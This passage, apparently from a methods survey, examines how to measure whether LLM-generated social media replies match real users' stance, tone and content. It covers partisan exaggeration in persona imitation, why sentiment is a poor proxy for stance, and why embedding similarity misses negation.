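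Rostami and colleagues labeled users instead of single posts. For each candidate, they retrieved the five posts that most seemed to support the candidate and the five that most seemed to oppose them, and gave them to a language model. Its labels were 81% accurate against expert judgments. The researchers found the test users through hashtags, many of which named a side, so users who show their side less openly may be harder to label.

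All of these tests used posts from real platforms. They give a fair idea of how well current methods label human comments, but a researcher labeling generated comments needs to check a sample of those too.

### Generative exaggeration

Nudo and colleagues used Political DEBATE to study whether imitations keep the politics of the people they imitate. They released the study in July 2025 and published it in the journal Online Social Networks and Media in January 2026. They tested a larger and a smaller model from each of the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families, and each model imitated the same 1,186 X users.

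The researchers scored 50 earlier tweets by each user: +1 for supporting the Republicans, −1 for supporting the Democrats and 0 for neutral. The leaning *L* was the average:

*L* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₅₀) / 50.

Users with a leaning below −0.25 counted as Democrats, those above 0.25 as Republicans, and the rest as neutral. A user with 13 pro-Democratic tweets and 37 neutral ones has a leaning of −0.26 and counts as a Democrat, while a user with 12 pro-Democratic tweets and 38 neutral ones has a leaning of −0.24 and counts as neutral. The neutral group can therefore include people who clearly favor one party but seldom say so.

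The study also defined neutral broadly, as any tweet that did not explicitly support a party or its candidates. One real reply in the study warned that people would lose their rights if they voted for Biden. Under a strict reading of the definition, this reply is neutral because it endorses nobody, although the classifier might well have labeled it Republican.

The models wrote replies under two conditions. In the leaning-only condition, the prompt gave the user's leaning as a number and explained the scale. In the history condition, it gave the user's names, biography and 30 past tweets instead of the number. Both prompts set a limit of 100 characters per reply.

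For Republican users, the share of DeepSeek's replies that were pro-Republican rose from about 45% with the leaning alone to 95% with the history. DeepSeek also produced the fall from 71% to 13% in neutral replies for neutral users, mentioned earlier. The cutoffs may explain part of that fall. A history with several pro-Harris tweets and no pro-Trump ones is good evidence that the user supports Harris, even if the average puts that user in the neutral group.

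The table gives the labels for all replies from real users and from the larger DeepSeek model, and the totals show that another factor was involved.

| Label of reply | Real users | DeepSeek, leaning only | DeepSeek, history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Democratic | 782 (20%) | 580 (15%) | 2,468 (63%) |
| Neutral | 1,877 (48%) | 2,116 (54%) | 293 (8%) |
| Pro-Republican | 1,234 (32%) | 1,197 (31%) | 1,130 (29%) |

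Almost half of the real replies were neutral, even though the users tweeted often about an election. When the prompt included users' histories, nearly all of DeepSeek's replies took a side. The model had apparently learned each user's leaning but not how often the user expressed it. The larger Gemini model came closest to the real users in this condition, with 36% neutral replies.

In the history condition, all six models wrote at least twice as many pro-Democratic replies as the real users did, and all six wrote fewer pro-Republican ones. This is surprising, given the researchers' conclusion that models exaggerate right-leaning users more. The models may have made users sound more left-leaning than they are, or the classifier may have missed support for Democrats in the real replies and caught it in the generated ones. The counts are consistent with either explanation, so people would have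 to read a sample of the real and generated replies to distinguish them.

Adding histories also made the models' replies more toxic. Nudo and colleagues scored each reply with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, and counted scores above 0.6 as toxic. About 5% of the human replies were toxic by this measure. Few generated replies were toxic in the leaning-only condition, but the Gemini models exceeded the human rate when given histories.

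The researchers then ranked each generated reply by toxicity against the 30 tweets in its prompt. A faithful imitation should land in the more toxic half only about half the time, but most models' replies usually landed there, and the Gemini models often produced a reply at least as toxic as all 30 tweets. The ranking is relative, so a fairly mild reply can rank as the most toxic if the user's own tweets were very gentle.

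The exaggeration is clearest in emojis and hashtags. Among replies labeled pro-Democratic, 13% of the real ones contained an emoji and 4% a hashtag, compared with 66% and 71% of those from DeepSeek with histories. The rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often as in real replies, and hashtags such as #MAGA and #kamalaharris2024 were up to 10 to 15 times as common.

However, adding the history made DeepSeek use more emojis but fewer hashtags. With the leaning alone, 83% of its pro-Democratic replies had contained a hashtag, so the history brought its hashtag use slightly closer to that of real users. In this study, more context did not always lead to more exaggeration.

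Nudo and colleagues suggest that training makes models favor slogans and other striking political words because these help predict the surrounding text, but they didn't test this. The prompt may have contributed, since it described the biography as a reflection of the user's ideology and values that should guide the model's priorities. The histories also contained only tweets about the election. Including tweets about other subjects, such as football or the user's children, might have made the imitation less narrowly political, as the researchers acknowledge.

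The hashtags may also have affected the stance labels. A reply ending in #MAGA is easy to classify, whereas a real user's complaint about gas prices may be labeled neutral. Some of the measured gap in partisanship could therefore come from how explicit political affiliation is in human and machine-generated comments.

### The consistency score

To summarize how well replies fit a user's politics, Nudo and colleagues defined a loss for each reply. Let *C* be the user's group (−1 for Democrat, 0 for neutral, +1 for Republican) and *s* the label of the reply on the same scale. Then

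loss = |*C* − *s*| / 2,

consistency = 1 − mean loss.

For a Republican user with *C* = +1 and four replies labeled +1, 0, +1 and −1, the losses are 0, 0.5, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.375, so the consistency is 0.625.

For Democrats and Republicans, the consistency formula simplifies to (1 + *m*)/2, where *m* is the average score of the replies. A reply scores +1 if it supports the user's own side, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it supports the other side. In the example, *m* is 0.25, which again gives a consistency of 0.625.

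A partisan user scores 0.5 if their replies are all neutral or if they back each side equally often. A score of 0 requires every reply to support the opposing side. Under the paper's formula, less openly political language moves the score toward 0.5, although the paper describes scores near 0 as a sign of such language.

For neutral users, a reply can be at most one step away from 0, so the loss never exceeds 0.5 and consistency ranges only from 0.5 to 1. DeepSeek's drop from 71% to 13% neutral replies lowers its consistency from about 0.86 to 0.57. That score is close to the worst possible, though it might look mediocre on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the ranges differ, scores for neutral and partisan users shouldn't be compared or averaged together.

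Nudo and colleagues also calculate the consistency score for the real replies, and a model should come close to that number rather than to a perfect 1. For example, a user with 13 pro-Republican tweets and 37 neutral ones counts as a Republican, but if their replies follow the same pattern, their consistency is 0.63. A model that praised Trump in every reply would score 1 but imitate this user poorly. In the leaning-only condition, most models were less consistent than the real Republicans. With histories, the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models were more consistent than the real partisans.

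Users with equal scores can behave differently. A user who supports their own side in half of their replies and is neutral in the rest scores 0.75, as does one who supports it in three quarters of their replies and attacks it in the rest. Reporting the shares of supporting, neutral and attacking replies alongside the score distinguishes the two. Nudo and colleagues also pool all the replies in a group, which gives frequent repliers more weight. Averaging within each user first would avoid this.

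### What stance labels leave out

A stance label does not show why someone holds a position. One person may oppose a border bill because they find it cruel, and another because they find it weak. If a model wrote comments for both that called the bill cruel, the stance labels would match perfectly, but the second comment would misrepresent that person's reason.

A three-way label also doesn't measure intensity. "I'll probably vote for her" and "she is the only hope for this country" both count as +1. Averaging a person's labels doesn't solve this, because the average reflects how often they take a side. A mild supporter who mentions their candidate in every tweet gets a leaning of +1, while a fanatic who mostly tweets about other things may count as neutral. Continuous scores like those of Griswold and colleagues are better for measuring intensity, if human raters can agree on them.

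Measuring stance toward a fixed target also hides which topics commenters choose. If real Trump supporters talk about prices and the imitations talk about the border, a classifier that measures only support for Trump will label both groups the same way. Extracting targets from the text recovers some of this information, as do measures based on partisan phrases.

A reply can also have the right stance but not fit the tweet it answers. Nudo and colleagues show a tweet scolding people who refuse to vote for Biden, to which a user replied with a warning against him. The smaller Gemini model, imitating that user, began with "Exactly!" and then called Biden a menace. Judged by stance label alone, this reply would be a success, although it opens by agreeing with a tweet it should be arguing against.

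DeepSeek's leaning-only replies are a real example of the mismatch described earlier, in which the overall mix of stances is right but the individuals are wrong. Their totals in the table are close to those of the real users. In the history condition, DeepSeek wrote 1,130 pro-Republican replies, and 95% of its replies for Republican users were pro-Republican, so it wrote at most about 1,190 replies for Republican users. In the leaning-only condition, about 45% of its replies for Republican users were pro-Republican, which is 535 at most. DeepSeek wrote 1,197 pro-Republican replies in that condition, so at least 660 of them were imitations of users who were Democrats or neutral. A paired comparison that counts every combination of labels would reveal this mismatch.

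## Sentiment, and why tone is not a position

Scoring tone takes much less effort than labeling stance, because free software can do it without any information about the subject. Researchers have therefore often used tone as a substitute for opinion, counting positive comments as support and negative ones as opposition. This method fails on Comment A, which supports the border bill but would be scored as negative by any reasonable measure of tone.

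### Tone, emotion, hostility and position

Aldayel and Magdy (2020), in *Stance Detection on Social Media*, note that a text such as "I am happy" has a sentiment even without a target. A text's sentiment can also be the opposite of its stance. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example of calling a policy "harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supports the policy.

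Sentiment is also coarser than emotion. Anger, fear and sadness are all negative, so a forum could move from anger to sadness without any change in its average sentiment. Toxicity is also distinct from sentiment. A comment mourning the victims of a bombing is negative but not rude. Cheerful mockery of an opponent can be toxic even if most of its words are positive. Nudo and colleagues found that user histories made generated replies more toxic, but this does not establish that the replies became more negative.

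Researchers don't always distinguish tone from position. Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, points out that they have used "sentiment" for emotions, for opinions and even for where the economy is heading. Readers of a sentiment result should therefore check what the program was built to score.

### Three ways to score tone

VADER, the word-list program mentioned earlier, adds up the ratings that people have given to the listed words in a text, with adjustments for things like capital letters, exclamation marks and negation. If the adjusted sum is *s*, the final score is

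*s* / √(*s*² + 15),

which always lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose the list contains only "shame" (−2), "welcome" (+2) and "fair" (+1). Comment A has a sum of −2 and comment B a sum of 3. Comment C says that the bill is *not* a welcome step toward a fair and orderly border. VADER checks the three words before each listed word for a negation and, if it finds one, multiplies the rating by −0.74. "Welcome" becomes −1.48, but "fair" is too far from "not" and stays at +1.

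| Comment | Stance on the bill | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | supports | −2 | −0.46 |
| B | supports | 3 | 0.61 |
| C | opposes | −0.48 | −0.12 |

The most negative comment is from a supporter. The only opponent's comment scores close to neutral, partly because the program mishandles the negation. But even a program that made no mistakes would give A's comment a negative score, because A is irritated.

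The formula does not correct for length. Two sentences like B in a row would sum to 6 and score 0.84, although the writer is no more enthusiastic than before. Generated comments that are longer than the human ones can therefore look more emotional just because they contain more words.

A comment's label also depends on the cutoff. VADER's developers suggest counting anything below −0.05 as negative, which would include comment A. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) uses −0.5, which would make A neutral.

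A classifier trained on texts labeled for tone uses each word's context, so it can learn that "I'd love to see them all lose" is hostile even though "love" is a positive word. It usually returns a probability for each label. These probabilities measure the classifier's confidence in each label, though researchers sometimes treat them as measures of intensity. A text given a 0.9 probability of anger is very likely angry, according to the classifier, but may be only mildly so.

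The third option is to ask a language model. Burnham had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama 3 model label 2,390 tweets about politicians three times, using one prompt for stance, one for emotional valence (whether the feeling is positive or negative) and one simply for sentiment. People had already labeled the stance of each tweet. For all three models, labels from the stance prompt matched the human labels best, and those from the valence prompt matched them worst.

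The sentiment labels agreed much more with the valence labels than with the stance labels. The models apparently treat "sentiment" as mostly emotional tone with some opinion mixed in. Burnham estimates that a researcher who used the sentiment prompt to measure opinion would get the right label at most about two-thirds of the time. He also tested the prompts on 2,000 other tweets that people had labeled for emotion, and found that asking for valence worked slightly better than asking for sentiment even for measuring tone. A prompt should therefore name what the researcher wants to measure and leave out the word "sentiment".

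### Three collections of political text

Two political scientists compared tone and stance in three collections of American political text, and their work is the main demonstration that tone is a poor substitute for stance.

The first collection covered the Women's March of January 2017, a protest against the incoming Republican administration. Other researchers had scored 2.5 million tweets about it with VADER and taken the tweets' mostly positive tone as a sign of broad support. The political scientists labeled 20,000 of these tweets by hand for both tone and stance. They trained BERT, a language model often used for classification, on the stance labels, and it reached an F1 score of 0.853 on tweets it had not seen.

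The earlier conclusion was still correct, but VADER had understated support for the march. Support was so common that even tweets in negative language were more likely to favor the march than to oppose it. Many supporters were angry about the election or afraid for their rights, and measuring tone made those feelings look like opposition to the march.

The second collection contained 7,146 survey answers that mentioned Donald Trump. The survey had asked people what about American politics made them proud, hopeful, angry or worried. The researchers counted answers about pride and hope as positive and the others as negative, and took each person's stance from their approval of Trump elsewhere in the survey. Tone and stance had a correlation of 0.51. Both labels are rough because they come from the survey's structure rather than from reading the answers, so someone who mentioned Trump only in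 passing still got a label for or against him.

The third collection contained tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court in 2018, during which Christine Blasey Ford accused him of sexual assault. His supporters were angry about the accusation and the delay, and his opponents were angry that he might be confirmed. In the hand-labeled tweets, tone and stance were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.03.

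The table gives F1 scores for how well several methods recovered the tone and stance labels. The support vector machine is an older kind of classifier that works from word counts.

| Method | Trump answers, tone | Trump answers, stance | Kavanaugh tweets, tone | Kavanaugh tweets, stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 0.664 | 0.620 | 0.754 | near chance |
| Support vector machine trained on tone | 0.831 | 0.723 | 0.943 | near chance |
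| BERT trained on tone | 0.875 | 0.724 | 0.954 | near chance |
| BERT trained on stance | lower than when trained on tone | 0.854 | near chance | 0.938 |

BERT could identify either the tone or the stance of the Kavanaugh tweets almost perfectly, but only after training on that same task.

### Why a better sentiment model does not help

The results in the table suggest that using a modern model instead of VADER would not close the gap. On the Trump answers, replacing the support vector machine with BERT raised the F1 score for tone from 0.831 to 0.875, but raised the score for stance only from 0.723 to 0.724.

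The arithmetic explains this. Suppose that tone is either positive or negative and that a program responds to nothing in the text except tone. Then, writing *r* for correlation,

*r*(program, stance) = *r*(program, tone) × *r*(tone, stance).

A better program raises the first term on the right, which cannot exceed 1. The second term depends on how people write, so no program can change it. Even a perfect tone scorer would therefore have a correlation with stance of only 0.51 on the Trump answers and 0.03 on the Kavanaugh tweets. Real programs can do slightly better because they also pick up some words that reveal a side, but the table shows that the gain is small.

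The mistake carries over into later analysis. Conservatives were much more likely than liberals to support Kavanaugh, and stance labels showed this clearly. With labels from the best tone classifier, the difference disappeared and Kavanaugh appeared unpopular with everyone. A researcher who used tone to check whether imitated conservatives and liberals disagree about a nominee could be misled in the same way.

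### Where tone and stance go together

The relation between tone and stance varies a lot between collections. Aldayel and Magdy examined 4,063 tweets about atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and abortion that people had labeled for both. More than half of the tweets were negative in tone. About 35% of the favorable tweets were positive in tone, as were 32.9% of the opposing ones, so knowing that a tweet was positive was almost no help in telling which side it took.

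They also calculated Cramér's V, which measures the association between two sets of categories on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.12. They interpret this as strong evidence that tone and stance are independent, which slightly overstates the result. In a sample of this size, 0.12 is well beyond what chance would produce, so the two are related, but too weakly to use one as a measure of the other.

The direction of the error from treating sentiment as stance depended on the topic, so no single correction would fix it. Of the tweets about atheism, 60% were positive but 63% opposed it, perhaps because many were cheerful expressions of faith. Half of the tweets about climate change were negative, but 59% agreed that it is a real concern.

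By contrast, Xu, Liu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Disentangled VAD Representations via a Variational Framework for Political Stance Detection*, report a strong correlation between tone and stance in two collections, though they don't give a coefficient. In one of these collections, which Aldayel and Magdy also used, Xu et al. describe the favorable tweets as a mixture of positive and negative, which hardly suggests a strong correlation.

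Their case therefore depends mainly on the other collection, P-Stance, which contains 21,574 tweets about Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders. Opposing tweets in P-Stance were mostly negative in tone, and favorable ones were mostly positive. But a language model assigned the tone labels, and Burnham's results show that such labels can partly reflect the writer's opinion rather than the tone. If the model labeled a tweet negative partly because it attacked Trump, the correlation between tone and stance would be too high.

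Still, a fairly strong relation between tone and stance is plausible here, because every tweet in P-Stance takes a side on a particular politician, and people often do that by simply praising or insulting the politician. Xu, Liu and Ananiadou also trained a stance classifier to predict tone as a secondary task, and it outperformed GPT-4o at detecting stance, so tone can be a useful clue to stance even where it is a poor substitute.

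In *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram*, Zafeiropoulos, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 87,617 messages from eight pro-Israel and eight pro-Palestine channels. Both groups wrote about deaths and victims, but the pro-Israel channels mostly used the neutral style of a news report, while the pro-Palestine channels were much more negative. The difference in tone was between reporting on the war in Gaza and suffering from it. A grieving message is negative whoever the dead are, so its tone alone would not reveal which side the writer supports.

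Researchers therefore have to check how tone relates to stance in each corpus. They can label a few hundred comments for both and count the combinations, with separate counts for human and generated comments. Suppose every comment in both sets supports a bill, but 40% of the human comments and 90% of the generated ones are positive in tone. A researcher who used tone to measure support would find a gap of 50 percentage points where there is none.

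*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) includes a real pair of this kind. In the original post, a person gloats that liberals dislike Trump's rise in the polls. A small Mistral model, biased in Trump's favor for the experiment, rewrote the post as an uplifting message about "shared dreams, values, and victory". Both versions favor Trump, but the original taunts his opponents and the rewrite sounds like a campaign speech. The classifiers' opinion score, which runs from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), rose from 0.709 to 0.982. The rewrite may express stronger support, or its support may just be easier to detect.

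### Warmer

Tone can show whether a generated debate is warmer, calmer or less varied than the real one, although it can't be used to measure position. Each comparison needs a different statistic. For warmth, it is the average sentiment score; for calm, how many comments express strong emotion, especially anger; and for variety, how widely the scores are spread. If five human comments score −0.8, −0.6, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, and five generated ones score −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.1, both sets average zero and are equally warm, but the human scores vary much more.

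The evidence that models write more warmly than people is fairly consistent. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models hold chatroom conversations in assigned roles and scored each message with VADER. The models' messages were more positive than those in two collections of human chats, except that OpenAI's o3 did not differ significantly from one of the collections. The study's two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less positive than the rest.

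The human chats came from paid crowd workers talking with strangers, which is among the friendliest kinds of online discussion. The models would probably have looked even warmer compared with a political forum. Bian and colleagues also varied group size from 2 to 32 participants, using a small Llama model. The tone became steadily more positive as groups grew beyond five participants. A simulation of a large forum could therefore be too warm even if a test with two or three participants had looked realistic.

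They suggest that training is responsible. In two datasets of ranked chatbot answers, of the kind developers use to make models more agreeable, the preferred answers were more positive than the rejected ones. They acknowledge that this fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because they didn't compare models trained with and without such data.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the subject. In the study of African-American Vernacular English, human sentences had an average VADER score of 0.135. Gemma (0.146) and Llama (0.160) scored close to that, and only GPT-4o (0.260) scored much higher. The gap appears to be wider on painful subjects. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) compares real and generated posts about disability. Of the real Reddit posts, 53% were negative, while three language models wrote predominantly positive ones. Words such as "grateful" and "proud"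 were typical of the generated posts. A simulated debate about disability benefits could easily leave out the frustration that drives real debates.

### Calmer

*Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied emotion in political discussion. The researchers gave 12,200 tweets and 10,900 Reddit comments about climate change to Gemma 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the response task, each model answered the post without any instructions. In the continuation task, the researchers told the model to assume it was the author and expand the text. A trained classifier then labeled every text as angry, disgusted, fearful, sad, joyful, surprised or neutral.

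The models often replaced emotion with neutrality. Gemma gave neutral replies to more than half of the Reddit comments in every emotional category. It kept more of the emotion when continuing a text, but only 34% of angry comments and 38% of fearful ones led to a continuation with the same label. Joy was preserved in just 10% of cases, so the models toned down positive emotion as well as negative.

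The models' output nevertheless stayed close to the posts in meaning. The researchers had a Gemini model rate 480 outputs from 1 to 5 for consistency with the original post, and most got high ratings. A human reviewer agreed with the ratings 75% of the time. The ratings show that the models stayed on topic and made sense, but not that they wrote what a real user would have written.

The study compares each model reply with the post it answers and not with a human reply, which is a more basic limitation for our purposes. People sometimes answer angry posts calmly or with a factual question, so without their replies we can't tell how much of the calming is peculiar to the models. The models also had no persona to imitate, so in the response task they wrote as chatbots.

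The results on emotional intensity are less reliable than the shift toward neutral labels. For each platform, Xu, Zhu and colleagues compare generated and human text in seven rows, one per emotion. The seven rows for Twitter are identical to the seven for Reddit, but with different emotion labels. For instance, the results for anger on Reddit reappear as the results for disgust on Twitter. This is probably a labeling or copying error. Xu, Zhu and colleagues also report in the abstract that the models moderated negative emotions, but write in the discussion that anger and fear increased in most cases.

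In *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents*, published in November 2026, Marigliano, Carragher and Carley provide a rough human baseline. They created 537 American and Canadian personas and had them respond to two events, the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* and the expansion of the 988 suicide hotline. They then compared the personas' emotions with Facebook users' reactions to links about the same events. The personas reproduced the broad patterns, with division over the first event and agreement over the second, but expressed too little anger.

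That agrees with the other evidence, though the comparison is indirect. Clicking an angry face on Facebook takes less commitment than writing an angry comment, so reactions may overstate how much anger people would put into words. Marigliano and colleagues also calculated each persona's baseline emotions from its personality traits, using weights they chose themselves. Those weights, rather than the language model, could explain some of the missing anger.

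Models don't mute emotion in every task, however. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that when models revised argumentative essays, positive words became 37% to 54% more common and negative words 24% to 38% more common. Human revisions usually changed any category of emotional words by less than 5%. A model can apparently add emotional vocabulary to a formal essay and still write unusually calm replies on a forum. Counting emotional words also differs from labeling the emotion of a whole text, so anyone who claims that models are "less emotional" needs to specify both the task and the measure.

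### Less varied

On a human platform, tone depends heavily on the subject and on what others have just said. One test of a simulation is whether its tone varies in the same way.

Altenburger and colleagues tested this on individual comments. They scored the human comment and the Llama 3 comment on each Facebook post in their dataset for eight tones, such as funny, worried and insulting. They estimated that when the human comment scored 1% higher, the generated comment scored 0.43% higher on average, ranging from 0.31% for surprise to 0.59% for worry.

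A perfect copy's score would rise by 1% when the original's rose by 1%, but the score of a second person commenting on the same post would rise by much less. In the researchers' analysis of about 665,000 human comments, the post and the characteristics of the people involved together explained between 30% and 48% of the variation in each tone. Two people commenting on the same post have at most that much in common, so when one person's score rises by 1%, the other's should rise by no more than about 0.3% to 0.5%. By this rough estimate, Llama 3 followed the tone of a post about as well as another person would have.

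That result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a difference in warmth. If Llama 3 had raised the warmth of every comment by the same proportion, the figures would be unchanged. The Facebook posts also covered many subjects, and political arguments may be harder to match.

Adding both people's ages and genders, and how close they were, to the prompt didn't help. The average fell slightly, from 0.429 to 0.413. Insults matched a little better, but self-disclosure dropped from 0.425 to 0.360. Altenburger and colleagues found that the model overreacted especially to friendship, much as other models overreacted to political leaning in Nudo and colleagues' study. Llama 3 also missed jokes. Under a post inviting parents to send their children to a summer camp, one person asked whether they could send their 46-year-old, who had anger issues. Llama 3 generated a comment thanking the poster and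 offering to consider sending a child of its own.

*The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that posts on Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, are mostly agreeable or neutral, and that the mix of tones is nearly the same in very different communities. On human platforms, by contrast, topic predicts tone well. A simulation with this fault could match Reddit's average tone while using a similar tone in forums about gun control and gardening.

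Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, studied how tone spreads in Moltbook conversations, using almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments. Negative posts attracted many more replies than neutral or positive ones, but the replies were usually neutral. This could be a problem for simulations of how outrage spreads, since a quarrel can't escalate if most of the replies calm it down. However, Moltbook's agents aren't imitating particular people, and a model told to play an angry partisan might behave differently.

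A calm tone can also hide a difference in position. *DOCKET* (2026) compares GPT-5 mini's comments on 558 proposed US regulations with comments from the public. In the model's comments, 86% of claims were requests to modify the rule, 5% opposed it and 2% supported it outright. The human figures were 44%, 30% and 12%. The model also seldom argued from values and more often raised points about procedure. A researcher who measured only tone might conclude that the model was more polite than the public and miss that it opposed the rules far less often.

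## Embedding similarity between a generated comment and a real one

A stance or sentiment label reduces a comment to a single number. An embedding captures much more, including the comment's subject, vocabulary and style, so researchers often use embedding similarity as a general measure of how close a generated comment is to the real one. However, two comments can have similar embeddings because they discuss the same subject, even if they disagree about it.

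### How a model learns to place texts

Developers train a sentence-embedding model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or two versions of the same sentence. At each step the model embeds a batch of pairs, and the training program adjusts it so that each text moves closer to its own partner and further from the other texts in the batch. This is called contrastive training. For a text *a* with partner *p*, a common version minimizes

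loss = −log( e^(*k* · cos(*a*, *p*)) / Σ e^(*k* · cos(*a*, *d*)) ),

where the sum runs over every candidate *d* in the batch, including *p*, and *k* is a constant.

Most of the other candidates concern unrelated subjects. The model can pick out the partner of a comment about a border bill from texts about recipes and football just by recognizing the subject. It rarely has to distinguish support for the bill from opposition, so training does little to teach it the difference.

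The cosine similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b* with *n* numbers each is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Some studies report cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity, so lower is better.

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, the first two for topic and the third for stance. Two comments on the same topic with opposite stances might be (2, 1, 0.5) and (2, 1, −0.5). Their cosine similarity is (4 + 1 − 0.25) / 5.25 = 0.905. A third comment, (−1, 2, 0.5), has the same stance as the first but a different topic, and its cosine similarity with the first is (−2 + 2 + 0.25) / 5.25 = 0.048. The pair with opposite stances scores much higher than the pair with the same stance because topic makes up 5 of the 5.25 in each squared length.

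If the stance numbers were 2 and −2, the opponents would have a cosine of 0.11 and the allies 0.44. The result therefore depends on how strongly the embedding weights stance. Nobody can read this weight directly from a real embedding, because it has hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers, and topic, stance, tone and format are each spread across many of them.

### Asking for one side and getting the other

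In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) measured how much embedding models neglect stance. They combined a claim with an instruction such as "Find statements rejecting", embedded the result, and retrieved the arguments with the closest embeddings. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three models they tested, returned an argument for the wrong side 39.7% of the time. The collection had almost equal numbers of supporting and attacking arguments, so a model that recognized topics perfectly but ignored stance would have been wrong about half the time. Qwen's embeddings therefore contain some information about stance, but not much.

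The researchers also deleted the word in the instruction that named the side, such as "rejecting", and measured the effect on the similarity scores. For arguments on the wrong side, the scores changed by only 0.036 on average. Adding a second model that reads the query and the argument together barely helped, and 38.5% of the results were still on the wrong side.

Contrastive training on arguments about the same claim worked much better. Training the model to place opposing arguments far apart cut the share of wrong-side results to 2% on claims held out from training. But the tuned model also became less sensitive to the subject. On a set of arguments written by GPT-5, the share of results that took the requested side of a different claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. A more varied training set reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

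An earlier system, *TATA* (2023), also used contrastive training to group texts with the same stance, as a step toward classifying stance. Such embeddings could help compare comments, but they would need testing on sarcasm and one-line replies, which are quite unlike formal arguments.

Studies of generated comments generally use untuned models. Schwager and colleagues scored their replies with the same Qwen3-Embedding-8B. That setup doesn't even include an instruction indicating that stance matters, so there is little reason to expect fewer confusions than Sparacino, Toni and Dejl found.

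### "Not" is a small word

Negation is the simplest way to reverse a position, and embedding models handle it badly. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a long official sentence about grants that begins by saying additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. The harmless edit added two words and the reversal only one, so the score followed the amount of changed text more closely than the change in meaning.

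That result comes from a single sentence and a single embedding model, SONAR, but *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) found the same weakness across many models. One test used the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", a close paraphrase of it, and its negation. The table shows how similar the paraphrase and the negation are to the original headline for five of the nine models in that test.

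| Embedding model | Paraphrase | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| e5-large-v2 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Eight of the nine models placed the negation closer than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie.

Cao then took a large collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. When people had rated the pair as very different, the first sentence was closer to its negation than to the other sentence in 99.27% of cases, which is unsurprising because the negation at least keeps the subject. More worryingly, the negation was also closer for about half of the pairs rated as roughly similar and almost a quarter of the pairs rated as most similar.

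Cao also found that giving more weight to the embedding dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations improved the results without retraining the model. The embedding therefore contains some of the information needed to tell them apart, but ordinary cosine similarity gives it little weight.

Comments B and C from the first section differ only by the word "not", so most embedding models would probably give them a similarity above 0.9. This also limits how well the models can judge either one against the real comment, A. Once every embedding has been scaled to length 1, the two scores can differ by at most

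|cos(A, B) − cos(A, C)| ≤ √(2 − 2 cos(B, C)).

If B and C have a similarity of 0.98, like the sentences about funding, the limit is √0.04 = 0.2. The gap reaches this limit only if A points exactly along the difference between B and C, so it would usually be much smaller. A model that wrote C in place of A would get almost the same score as one that wrote B, even though C opposes the bill that A supports.

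Schwager and colleagues' examples show something similar with real replies. Under a post complaining that Skittles had "gone completely woke", the real user agreed and called the brand pathetic. The generated reply appeared to insult the original poster, yet its similarity to the real reply was 0.73. Under a post about a father's death, the real and generated replies both offered condolences, but their similarity was slightly lower, at 0.71. The scores are not always this misleading. Under a complaint about a pointless meeting, a sympathetic reply scored 0.78 against the real one, while one telling the poster to be grateful for having a job scored only 0.42.

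Arguing with someone can also raise similarity, because it usually involves repeating some of their words, as when a commenter quotes an opponent's slogan to mock it. Albayrakoglu and Aydin (2026), in *High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts*, compared encyclopedia entries on three rival theories of ethics, each of which discusses the other two. Removing passages about the rival theories, along with names, headings and other material, lowered similarity in 23 of 24 comparisons. The other deletions make it hard to tell how much of the drop came from removing the passages about rival theories, and the entries, at over 12,000 words each, are much longer than typical political comments.

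### Why 0.6 can be worse than 0.3

Similarity scores depend heavily on the embedding model. Schwager and colleagues compared one set of generated English replies with the real replies and found an average similarity of 0.58 with Qwen's embeddings, 0.57 with Gemma's and 0.72 with LuxEmbedder's. Cao found that E5 models gave scores between 0.6 and 1 even to pairs that people had rated as unrelated, while most other models spread the same pairs between 0.2 and 0.8.

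Comparing similarity scores across papers is unreliable. Pagan and colleagues report median similarities of about 0.2 on X and 0.3 on Bluesky. Schwager and colleagues report higher figures, but this isn't evidence that their models imitated people better, because the two studies used different embedding models and posts.

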